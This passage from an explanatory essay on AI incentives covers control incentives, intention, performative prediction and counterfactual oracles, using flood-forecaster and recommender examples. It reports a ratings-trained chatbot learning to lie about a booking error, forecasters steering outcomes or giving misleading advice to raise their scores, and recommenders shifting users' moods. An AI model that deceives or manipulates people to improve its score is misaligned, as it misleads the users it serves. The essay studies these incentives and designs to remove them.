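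All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to higher ratings, as they do in this setting. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward manipulation in their feedback. The booking example doesn't depend on such users, since anyone who cannot see the error might reward the lie. The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can teach a chatbot to exploit this kind of path, but it does not show how often deployed chatbots manipulate people.

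### Control incentives and intentions

One might say that the chatbot *intends* to mislead its users. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention precisely in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have done so had the action not affected that outcome.

Ward and colleagues refine the idea by comparing the chosen action with an alternative. If guaranteeing the outcome would make the alternative just as good, the outcome was the reason for the choice. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to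 destroy the car.

This test is stricter than the one for a control incentive when applied to the recommender. The first row below shows the same user as before, and the other two show users with different habits. Political posts still make each user angry, and neutral posts still leave them calm.

| Clicks per ten posts | Political, angry | Political, calm | Neutral, angry | Neutral, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
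| User who clicks on anything when angry | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| User who prefers political posts | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| User who clicks less when angry | 7 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Political posts are optimal for all three users. The first two columns differ in every row, so there is always a control incentive on the user's mood. For the last user, the recommender gets two fewer clicks because of the anger. This is still a control incentive because the definition only requires the score to change, in either direction.

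Only the first user's anger passes the test for intention. If this user were going to be angry anyway, neutral posts would get 8 clicks, as many as political posts. With the other two users, political posts would still be better, so making them angry is not the reason for choosing those posts.

Carey adds a reverse test, which removes the effect from the chosen policy instead of adding it to the alternative. If the first user stayed calm, political posts would get only 5 clicks, fewer than the 6 that neutral posts get. The anger is therefore intended in this sense too, and again the other two users fail the test. But the two tests can give different results. Suppose the first user, when angry, clicked on only 4 neutral posts. Guaranteeing the anger would no longer make neutral posts as good as political ones, but removing it would still make political posts worse than neutral ones.

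Intentions also depend on what the agent believes, so these tests use the agent's own causal model, whereas a control incentive depends on the actual environment. A system with a false model could have one without the other. Ward and colleagues still prove that intention and control incentives have the same graphical test, and Carey extends the proof to the reverse version. A graph that correctly represents both the world and the agent's beliefs can therefore rule out all of them.

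Ward and colleagues also propose testing whether an agent's behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed, which requires no access to the agent's beliefs. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of them, so getting the coin was not the reason for their behaviour. Agents trained with coins in various places did change course.

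The test is harder to interpret when applied to a language model. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, although the result, taken at face value, means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

### Why one variable cannot have both incentives

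A response incentive on a variable requires a directed path from the variable to the decision, while a control incentive requires a directed path from the decision to the variable. Together the two paths would form a loop, and causal influence diagrams cannot contain loops. So in a diagram with one decision, no variable can have both incentives.

A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it both responds to the temperature and controls it. But these are two variables, the temperature now and the temperature later:

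$$\text{temperature now}\to\text{heater setting}\to\text{temperature later}\to\text{score}.$$

The thermostat responds to the temperature before it acts and controls the temperature afterward. Likewise, a recommender responds to users' original opinions and controls their opinions after its recommendations have influenced them. A diagram with a single node for "temperature" or "opinions" would hide this difference, so the analyst has to show when each variable takes its value.

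The result also applies to only one decision at a time. If the thermostat acts every minute, the temperature at 12:01 comes after the decision at 12:00 and before the decision at 12:01, so it can have a control incentive relative to the earlier decision and a response incentive relative to the later one. An analyst could instead treat the choice of the thermostat's whole policy as a single decision. Every later temperature would then be downstream of that decision and could not have a response incentive, even though the policy reacts to temperature. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that this approach obscures which decision an incentive belongs to.

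When there are several decisions, an incentive at one can depend on the policy at another. Carey's example is a lock with two dials and the combination 9–9. If the first dial is at 9, the setting of the second determines whether the lock opens, so there is a control incentive on the lock. If the first dial is at 8, no setting of the second can open the lock, and the incentive disappears.

For systems as a whole, all four combinations of the two incentives are possible:

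| System | What determines its score | Responds to | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | whether the reading matches the temperature | current temperature | nothing outside it |
| Sprinkler timer with a fixed schedule | how green the lawn is | nothing outside it | soil moisture and grass |
| Thermostat | how close the room stays to a target | current temperature | later temperature |
| Program that prints the first thousand primes | whether the numbers are correct | nothing outside it | nothing outside it |

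For the timer, the decision is the designer's choice of schedule. The designer chooses without seeing the weather, so the decision has no incoming arrows and nothing to respond to, but it still affects the lawn.

### Which variables a system is said not to control

Like the thermometer, the flood forecaster tracks the world without steering it. The only arrow out of its forecast leads to the score, so the forecaster cannot have a control incentive on the flood, the storm or the gauge.

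| Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Storm | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Flood | 0.1 | no | no |
| Score | 0.1 | no | yes |

The forecaster would gain as much from controlling the flood as from controlling the storm, but it can affect neither. Whether that potential gain makes its objective world-directed is a separate question.

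The last row applies far beyond this example, because any system whose decisions can change its expected score has a control incentive on that score. Here, when the gauge reports a storm, forecasting "flood" has an expected score of about 0.79 and forecasting "no flood" about 0.21. A claim that a system has "no control incentive" must therefore specify the variables it covers, which for a tracker are those outside the system.

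The single arrow from forecast to score may also leave out variables. If a clerk reads the forecast and enters the result in a log, the clerk's entry lies on the path to the score, so the forecaster can have a control incentive on it. If the entry counts as outside the forecaster, the claim that the forecaster controls nothing outside itself would be false.

Whether a variable admits a control incentive can also depend on which part of a program the analyst treats as the system. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the system and its score is the actual reward, the next state lies on the path from the action to the reward, so it admits a control incentive. If the system is only the part that picks actions and its score is the estimated reward, the action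 affects the score directly, so the next state is a side effect with no control incentive, even though the program behaves the same way.

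## How tracking can create a reason to steer

The flood forecaster tracks the river without steering it only as long as nobody acts on its forecasts. Once people act on them, it can gain a reason to steer the river, even if it is still scored the same way.

Suppose the town publishes the forecasts, and the operators of a dam respond to each warning by releasing water to make room for the storm. On a dry night, the release floods the street with probability $q$. On a stormy night, the street floods anyway. The probability of a flood is now

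$$P(Y=1)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S=1\\ q & \text{if } S=0 \text{ and the forecast is "flood"}\\ 0 & \text{if } S=0 \text{ and the forecast is "no flood".}\end{cases}$$

If the forecaster follows the gauge, the score is $0.9+0.07q$. The forecast is still right whenever the gauge is, and false alarms, which occur on 7% of nights, now come true with probability $q$. If the forecaster always warns, the score is $0.3+0.7q$, because the forecast is right on every stormy night and on a fraction $q$ of the dry ones. The two policies tie when $0.6=0.63q$, or $q\approx 0.952$.

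The graph has a new path, $D \to Y \to U$, so it admits a control incentive on the flood. The incentive exists for every $q$ above zero. After a storm report, a warning is right with probability $0.79+0.21q$. If we keep the warning but let the river behave as it would have after a forecast of "no flood", that probability falls to 0.79.

Yet as long as $q$ is below 0.952, the best policy is still to repeat the gauge. The forecasts are the same every night as those of a forecaster that nobody listens to, so they don't reveal the control incentive. The street does flood more often (at $q=0.9$, on 36.3% of nights instead of 30%), but the extra floods are a by-product of unintentional forecasting errors.

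When $q$ is above 0.952, the forecaster does best by warning every night, even when the gauge shows no storm. At $q=1$ the street floods every night and the forecaster scores 1. It no longer needs the gauge, so the response incentives on the gauge and the storm disappear. The graph still admits them, but with these numbers the forecaster steers whether the street floods instead of tracking the storm.

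The threshold depends on how well the forecaster can track. With a gauge that is right 70% of the time, always warning is the better policy once $q$ exceeds about 0.82. With a 99% gauge, $q$ has to exceed about 0.996.

Whether the forecaster intends these floods depends on the test. On a night when $q=1$ and the gauge shows no storm, a warning would be right only 4.5% of the time if it had no effect on the river, so the flood counts as intended under Carey's reverse test. It does not count as intended under the test from Ward and colleagues, because "no flood" would still be the wrong forecast if the flood were guaranteed.

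### Warnings that prevent floods

Most warnings are meant to have the opposite effect. Suppose a warning leads the operators to lower the reservoir in time, which averts a flood with probability $a$, and that false alarms do no harm. Following the gauge now scores $0.9-0.27a$, because each flood averted after a correct storm report makes a correct forecast wrong. Never warning still scores 0.7, so it scores higher than following the gauge when $a$ exceeds about 0.74.

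At $a=1$, a forecaster that follows the gauge scores 0.63 and the street floods on 3% of nights, while a silent forecaster scores 0.7 and the street floods on 30%. Rewarding accuracy alone would therefore favour withholding warnings that could prevent nine in ten floods.

Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the field that studies this feedback. Its example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. A traffic service that predicts a quiet road can make its own forecast wrong by sending drivers there. *Dissecting Performative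 Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

### Learning and steering

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which differs from model to model. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

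$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that *this* model's deployment produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})).$$

The two ideas coincide when the distribution is fixed, but not in the town with the dam. The table shows what happens at $q=1$ under each of the four policies, and which policy would look best to someone who examined the resulting records.

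| Policy in use | Nights with a flood | Accuracy | Best policy on those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 30% | 70% | follow the gauge |
| Follow the gauge | 37% | 97% | follow the gauge |
| Contradict the gauge | 93% | 73% | always warn |
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | always warn |

Following the gauge and always warning are both stable, but only always warning is optimal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways a new model $\theta$ can achieve a low performative risk when an older model $\phi$ produced the current data:

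$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

*Learning* means fitting the data as they are, and *steering* means moving the data to where they are easier to fit. Let $\phi$ be the policy of following the gauge, let $\theta$ be always warning, and let the loss be the share of wrong forecasts. On the existing records, always warning would be wrong on 63% of nights. Deploying it changes the river so much that the steering term is $-0.63$, so the total loss is zero. Always warning succeeds entirely through steering, and a developer who tested it on last year's records would reject it.

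This is why ordinary retraining can leave a steering policy undiscovered. Suppose the developers first train on records from before publication, when only storms caused floods, and get a policy of following the gauge. They publish its forecasts and retrain every year on the latest records. In those records, following the gauge is right on 97% of nights and always warning would be right on 37%, so they never switch to always warning. A control incentive is present throughout, but this kind of retraining doesn't respond to it because it treats past outcomes as fixed.

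Retraining can also get stuck at a steering policy. Always warning is stable whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.476, even though following the gauge is better until $q$ reaches 0.952. If $q=0.5$, a cautious town that starts by issuing a warning every night makes correct forecasts 65% of the time, while following the gauge would be right 93.5% of the time. But in the town's records, the street flooded on 52% of the nights when the gauge reported no storm, so the extra warnings look justified. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never give anyone a reason to change it.

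When warnings avert floods, there may be no stable policy. If $a$ exceeds about 0.37, fewer than half of the storm reports in the records precede a flood, so retraining stops the warnings. After a year without warnings, 79% of storm reports precede a flood, and retraining brings the warnings back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a medical case in which a similar mistake could occur. Asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of this prediction, it would remove the reason for their low risk.

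A theorem by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gives conditions that rule out both traps. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond mildly enough to the model, meaning $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the gradient of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Yes-or-no forecasts do not satisfy the convexity condition, since a small change in the data can flip the best forecast.

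The strength of the feedback also depends on who is forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, this power sets an upper limit on how much the firm can gain from steering. In one model of competing platforms, two perfectly interchangeable services are enough to reduce it to zero. The town's single official forecast is at the other extreme.

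### Forecasts stated as probabilities

The figure of 0.952 depends on the yes-or-no format, where the forecaster can distort its forecast only by reversing it, so steering is worthwhile only with near-total influence. A forecaster that states a probability can shift it slightly, and then almost any influence makes some distortion worthwhile.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, analyse a model of this kind. Leave the gauge aside and suppose that the probability of a flood, $P$, is a weighted average of the forecast $F$ and the usual rate of 0.3:

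$$P=\alpha F+(1-\alpha)\,0.3.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the forecast's influence. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, its expected value has two parts:

$$(F-P)^2+P(1-P).$$

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. An honest forecast makes the first part zero, and its slope there is also zero, so a slight misstatement barely increases it. The second part has slope $\alpha(1-2P)$. So unless $\alpha$ is zero or $P$ is one half, the forecaster can gain by moving its forecast slightly towards whichever outcome is already more likely.

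With $\alpha=0.2$, an honest forecast of 30% matches the actual probability of flooding and has an expected penalty of 0.210. The best-scoring forecast is about 23%, which lowers the actual probability to about 29% and the expected penalty to 0.207. At $\alpha=0.375$, the best-scoring forecast is zero, although the street still floods on 19% of nights. These gains are small, but they don't require unusual influence.

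Tsoy and colleagues compare this forecaster with a naive one that ignores its own influence and reports the most recently observed average. When forecasts are self-fulfilling and the system starts in equilibrium, the naive forecaster has a worse score but does not distort anything. When forecasts are self-defeating, the naive forecaster is both more biased and more disruptive. If the forecaster is instead scored before the world reacts, honesty is best in a single round, but with two rounds it does better by distorting the first forecast to make the second outcome more predictable.

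Using a *proper scoring rule* does not necessarily fix this. Under such a rule, the squared penalty for example, a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting its actual beliefs, but this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of the assumption to 1956.

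In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning it matches the forecaster's beliefs about what will happen once the forecast is out. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score higher than the honest one, even when there is exactly one honest forecast. If we draw the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

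Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distortion. For yes-or-no events under the squared penalty, the forecast can be off by at most its influence times its distance from 50%. The example with $\alpha=0.2$ reaches this limit because the forecast is about 27 points from 50%, and a fifth of that is the 5-point error. Other scoring rules for yes-or-no events can make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for a given mistake must then vary enormously between, for example, probabilities near one half and probabilities near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, they found that the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

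An honest forecast exists in a wide range of cases. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast remains accurate after publication. Suppose a storm is certain and emergency crews work harder when the forecast probability of a flood is higher, so that a forecast of $F$ makes the actual probability $1-F$. A forecast of 50% is then accurate and honest, but it may not be very informative to residents.

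When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be correct. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. On the quadratic score they use, where higher is better, the 10% and 90% forecasts both earn 0.82 and the 60% forecast earns 0.52. So even if we restrict the AI to honest answers, it still scores higher for some futures than for others, and it scores the same for a probable bank run as for an improbable one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies the same freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers as a problem for AI systems that people consult as oracles.

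### How training finds the incentive

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a model could come to steer outcomes even if training on past records ignores its forecasts' influence. A model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to. Selection among models, including economic competition, can favour those whose predictions happen to make the world easier to predict. A model trained entirely on historical data might also generalise in an unintended way once it has learned that its predictions can affect outcomes, so safe training records do not by themselves guarantee a safe forecaster after deployment.

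Krueger and colleagues tested selection in 2020. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would find it with enough capacity and training. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. Predicting zero for both is best in the short run. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a small extra penalty now makes the next prediction easier.

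Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often sacrificed current accuracy to make the future more predictable, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Only the training procedure had changed, not the penalty, and the new procedure could select learners that had benefited from their own earlier influence.

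A second test showed that steering can also arise without selection. A program played a repeated game with two moves. The first paid more immediately, and the second raised the next round's reward. The program used Q-learning and was set to consider only the immediate reward, but in three of five runs it chose the second move 80–90% of the time. Its past and present moves were correlated, so the second move tended to coincide with rewards that the same move had raised in the previous round.

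Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both readers' interests and which readers kept coming back. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and changed the readers more. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it caused larger changes only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak predictors could not exploit the incentive. Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely stopped the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. These are all toy settings with an opportunity to steer built in. They show that a change in training method can turn a tracker into a system that steers, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in practice.

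A forecaster can also raise its expected score by giving misleading advice. Suppose a user asks what would happen under each of two actions and wants to maximise the chance of a good outcome. Action A has a 50% chance and action B a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the user to choose A, which is as hard to predict as a coin toss, so the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is $-0.69$. If it instead claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B, and the expected score rises to $-0.56$. The lie about A doesn't lower the score because nobody finds out what A would have led to.

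Hudson, who takes this example from Othman and Sandholm, trained small neural networks to advise a simulated user choosing among eight actions. The training procedure was designed to account for how each prediction would affect the user's choice. These advisers became the most accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing when the drop began. Someone who checked only the predictions about actions the user took would have seen continual improvement.

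### Forecasts that people act on

Whether this matters for a particular forecast depends on the forecast's causal effect on the outcome, which is hard to measure. In the town with $q=1$, every storm report leads to a warning and every warning is followed by a flood. An analyst with no separate record of storms would conclude that the gauge never raises a false alarm. The town could discover this mistake by withholding some warnings at random. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe randomised predictions as one setting in which data can reveal a forecast's causal effect.

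From 2012, Wisconsin ran an early warning system that predicted whether pupils would finish high school on time and labelled them as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied its forecasts for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. But a high-risk label was meant to prompt help that would get the pupil to graduate on time, making the forecast wrong.

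To see whether it did, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, who should be almost identical apart from their labels. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from $-2$ to 11.6. Perdomo Silva's thesis *Performative Prediction* (2023), which includes the study, concludes that the scores are not performative. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes both no effect and a large one. Weak follow-up may partly explain the lack of a clear effect, since *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores.

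A more effective programme would have made the forecasts look less accurate. The state retrained its models each year on recent cohorts, so if help had reached the high-risk pupils and worked, later models might have rated similar pupils as low-risk. The same cycle occurs in the town whose warnings avert floods.

People can also make a forecaster more accurate, without any retraining, by changing their own behavior. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted whether they would take both boxes or only the second. The first box held a dollar. The second held three dollars if the prediction was that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In a five-round version with 201 people, the "AI" was a fixed script that always made the same prediction for a given participant. Its overall accuracy still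 rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because participants who were always predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so. However, the predictions also determined the payoffs, so people who kept finding the second box empty had an ordinary reason to take the sure dollar too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human adaptation alone can raise accuracy, but weaker evidence that people conform to a forecast for its own sake.

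For language models, current research provides more evidence on whether the arrow exists than on whether models exploit it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how a model can change the tasks its users attempt. It cites laboratory evidence that people adjust their prompts to get better results and become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. If users stop bringing a chatbot the tasks it fails at, its success rate rises while its abilities stay the same. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did learn to exploit its influence on users, but it was rewarded based on their ratings, not on how accurately it forecast something.

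### Choosing where to look

A forecaster can acquire a control incentive even if nobody reads its forecasts. Suppose it makes two decisions each night. It first chooses which of two gauges to consult, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time. It then sees the reading and makes its forecast. Only storms cause floods again. The relevant path is

$$\text{choice of gauge}\to\text{reading}\to\text{forecast}\to\text{score}.$$

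If the forecaster repeats whatever it reads, choosing the better gauge raises its expected score from 0.9 to 0.99. We can check for a control incentive at the first decision by keeping the choice of the 99% gauge but substituting the reading that the 90% gauge would have given. The expected score falls to 0.9, so the first decision has a control incentive on the reading. The second decision has a response incentive on the same reading, just as a thermostat's later decision has a response incentive on the temperature that follows its earlier one.

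Here the forecaster has a reason to steer, by choosing its gauge, only because its later forecast tracks the reading. If it always said "no flood", it would score 0.7 with either gauge and have no reason to prefer one. The same holds for any system that can run a search, move a camera or ask a question before it answers. To the extent that its answer depends on what it finds, it has a reason to influence what it finds.

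This control incentive applies to the reading but not to the river, because the choice of gauge cannot affect the flood. A better gauge can even remove a reason to interfere with the river, because a more accurate forecaster gains less from controlling the flood. If the forecaster could guarantee a dry street by giving up 0.05 points, doing so would raise its expected score with the 90% gauge but not with the 99% one.

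But the steps a system takes to get information may affect more than its instruments. A forecaster that asks the dam operators about their plans may change those plans, and the diagram then needs an arrow from the question to the river. The outcome being forecast also has to stay the same. Suppose the forecaster could choose which river to forecast, and a second river floods on only 1% of nights. It could move there, always say "no flood", and score 0.99 without looking at any gauge, the same score it gets with the better gauge at home. Something similar happened in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

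## Designs that keep the response and remove the reason to control

In the town with the dam, only the forecaster's reason to steer depends on the path from the forecast through the flood to the score, $D \to Y \to U$. A designer can remove that reason and keep the reason to track by cutting only that path.

The score has to depend on a flood that storms can cause but the forecast can't influence. If the score ignored the flood altogether, the forecaster would have no reason to steer it, but it would also have nothing to predict and no reason to consult the gauge. One way to remove the forecast's influence is to hide some forecasts and score only those. Another is to calculate what would have happened if the system's decision had not affected the protected variable.

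### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) takes the first approach. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. The paper proposes a *counterfactual oracle*. On a few random occasions, nobody sees this oracle's answer, and an automatic system scores it against the eventual outcome. On all other occasions, people read the answer only after the oracle has received a score of zero and shut down.

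Suppose the town withholds a random 5% of its forecasts and scores only those, and every warning it does publish causes a flood ($q=1$). Following the gauge is right on 90% of the withheld nights, so it earns $0.05\times0.9=0.045$ per night on average. Always warning is right only when there is a storm, so it earns $0.05\times0.3=0.015$. Always warning was the best policy when the town scored published forecasts, but now it earns less than never warning, which earns 0.035.

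*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a *twin network*, which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other. The forecast can still affect the real flood, but the real flood no longer has an arrow to the score. The score depends on the flood in the unread copy, which the forecast cannot reach. For any gauge reading $O$ and any forecast $d$,

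$$P(Y=1\mid O,\ \text{unread},\ \mathrm{do}(D=d))=P(Y=1\mid O,\ \text{unread}).$$

The storm still influences both the gauge and this flood, so the response incentives on the gauge and the storm remain. If the forecaster gives probabilities and the town scores them with a proper scoring rule, the best answers are 79% after a storm report and about 5% otherwise.

These figures describe what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, and publishing it may change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction, the network learns to predict 6,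 and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would still be correct after publication.

For warnings, it is often most useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent them. The dam operators need to know how likely a flood is if they do nothing. Scoring unread forecasts also removes the reward for never warning in the town whose warnings avert every flood. On unread forecasts there, following the gauge scores 0.045, compared with 0.035 for never warning.

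A resident deciding whether to move the car tonight needs a forecast that accounts for being read, because the operators will have read it too. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes the general objection that anyone reading an answer that assumes nobody will read it knows that the assumption is false. It proposes instead that the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however readers narrow it down, so the oracle cannot choose among self-fulfilling answers. In simple cases, this set is an interval from the probability if no answer is given to a self-fulfilling probability.

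Hudson discusses asking instead for a separate prediction for each action that readers might take. If a forecast affects the river only through what the dam operators do, it has no further effect once we specify their action. But as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes, we can observe outcomes only for the actions that readers take, which is why a forecaster could gain by lying about action A. Hudson's remedy is zero-sum competition between forecasters.

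Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if publishing the oracle's answer does not change which answer is best. The yes-or-no flood forecast has this property as long as $q$ is below 0.952, the point at which warning every night becomes the better policy. In that range, scoring only unread forecasts does not change the forecaster's best policy. When $q$ is higher, it prevents the forecaster from flooding the street every night, though false alarms still cause some floods.

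The guarantee holds only if the town picks the withheld nights at random and the forecaster cannot distinguish them from other nights. The forecaster scores zero whenever people read its forecast, so if it could identify those nights, it would have no reason to be accurate on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring and that the scoring can settle the question. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also cannot ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is withheld, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second's answer.

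Withholding forecasts also has drawbacks. If warnings avert every flood, hiding 5% of forecasts lets through about five floods a year, and the forecaster gets feedback on only about 18 nights a year. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding forecasts only in the model the system uses for planning. The town then receives every warning, but the model has to predict correctly what would happen without them.

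### Scoring a user whose opinions have not changed

Users can click only on posts they see, so a recommender's designers cannot hide the posts and wait for the result. They have to estimate what a user with unchanged opinions would have clicked. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user, before the posts affected that user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it individually.

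*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalises this idea. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs may be. Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $a$ the action under consideration and $\bar a$ a default action. The objective scores $a$ by

$$U_{Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

which is the score if the system takes action $a$ but $Z$ has the value it would have had under $\bar a$. This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive, now used as the training objective. It cuts every path from the action to $Z$ in the calculation, so there can be no control incentive on $Z$.

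For the user who clicks on anything when angry, political posts used to win by 8 clicks to 6 because they made the user angry. If the default is neutral posts, the objective counts the clicks that a calm user would make, which are 5 on political posts or 6 on neutral ones, so neutral posts win. If the default were political posts, the objective would count the clicks that an angry user would make, which are 8 on either kind of post, so the recommender would have no reason to prefer neutral ones. With either default, the recommender still has reason to adapt to the opinions that the user had before seeing any posts.

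The paper describes three ways to set the value of $Z$. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how $Z$ normally changes or hold $Z$ at its current value.

A small test shows how a system can respond to a variable without trying to control it. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long way and earns 1, but it takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason. When the experimenters made 10% of this agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average score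 to 1.43. With an added penalty of 11 points for pushing, its average would be 0.9, and the ordinary agent would score $-1$.

The second test used the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 parallel environments. Over 2,000 training steps, repeated with 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting $Z$ slowed the drift in users' preferences. Accuracy did not fall much, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty, which the experimenters had not marked as delicate, changed as much as before. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving the learners between environments, slowed the drift at first, but it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences eventually drifted further.

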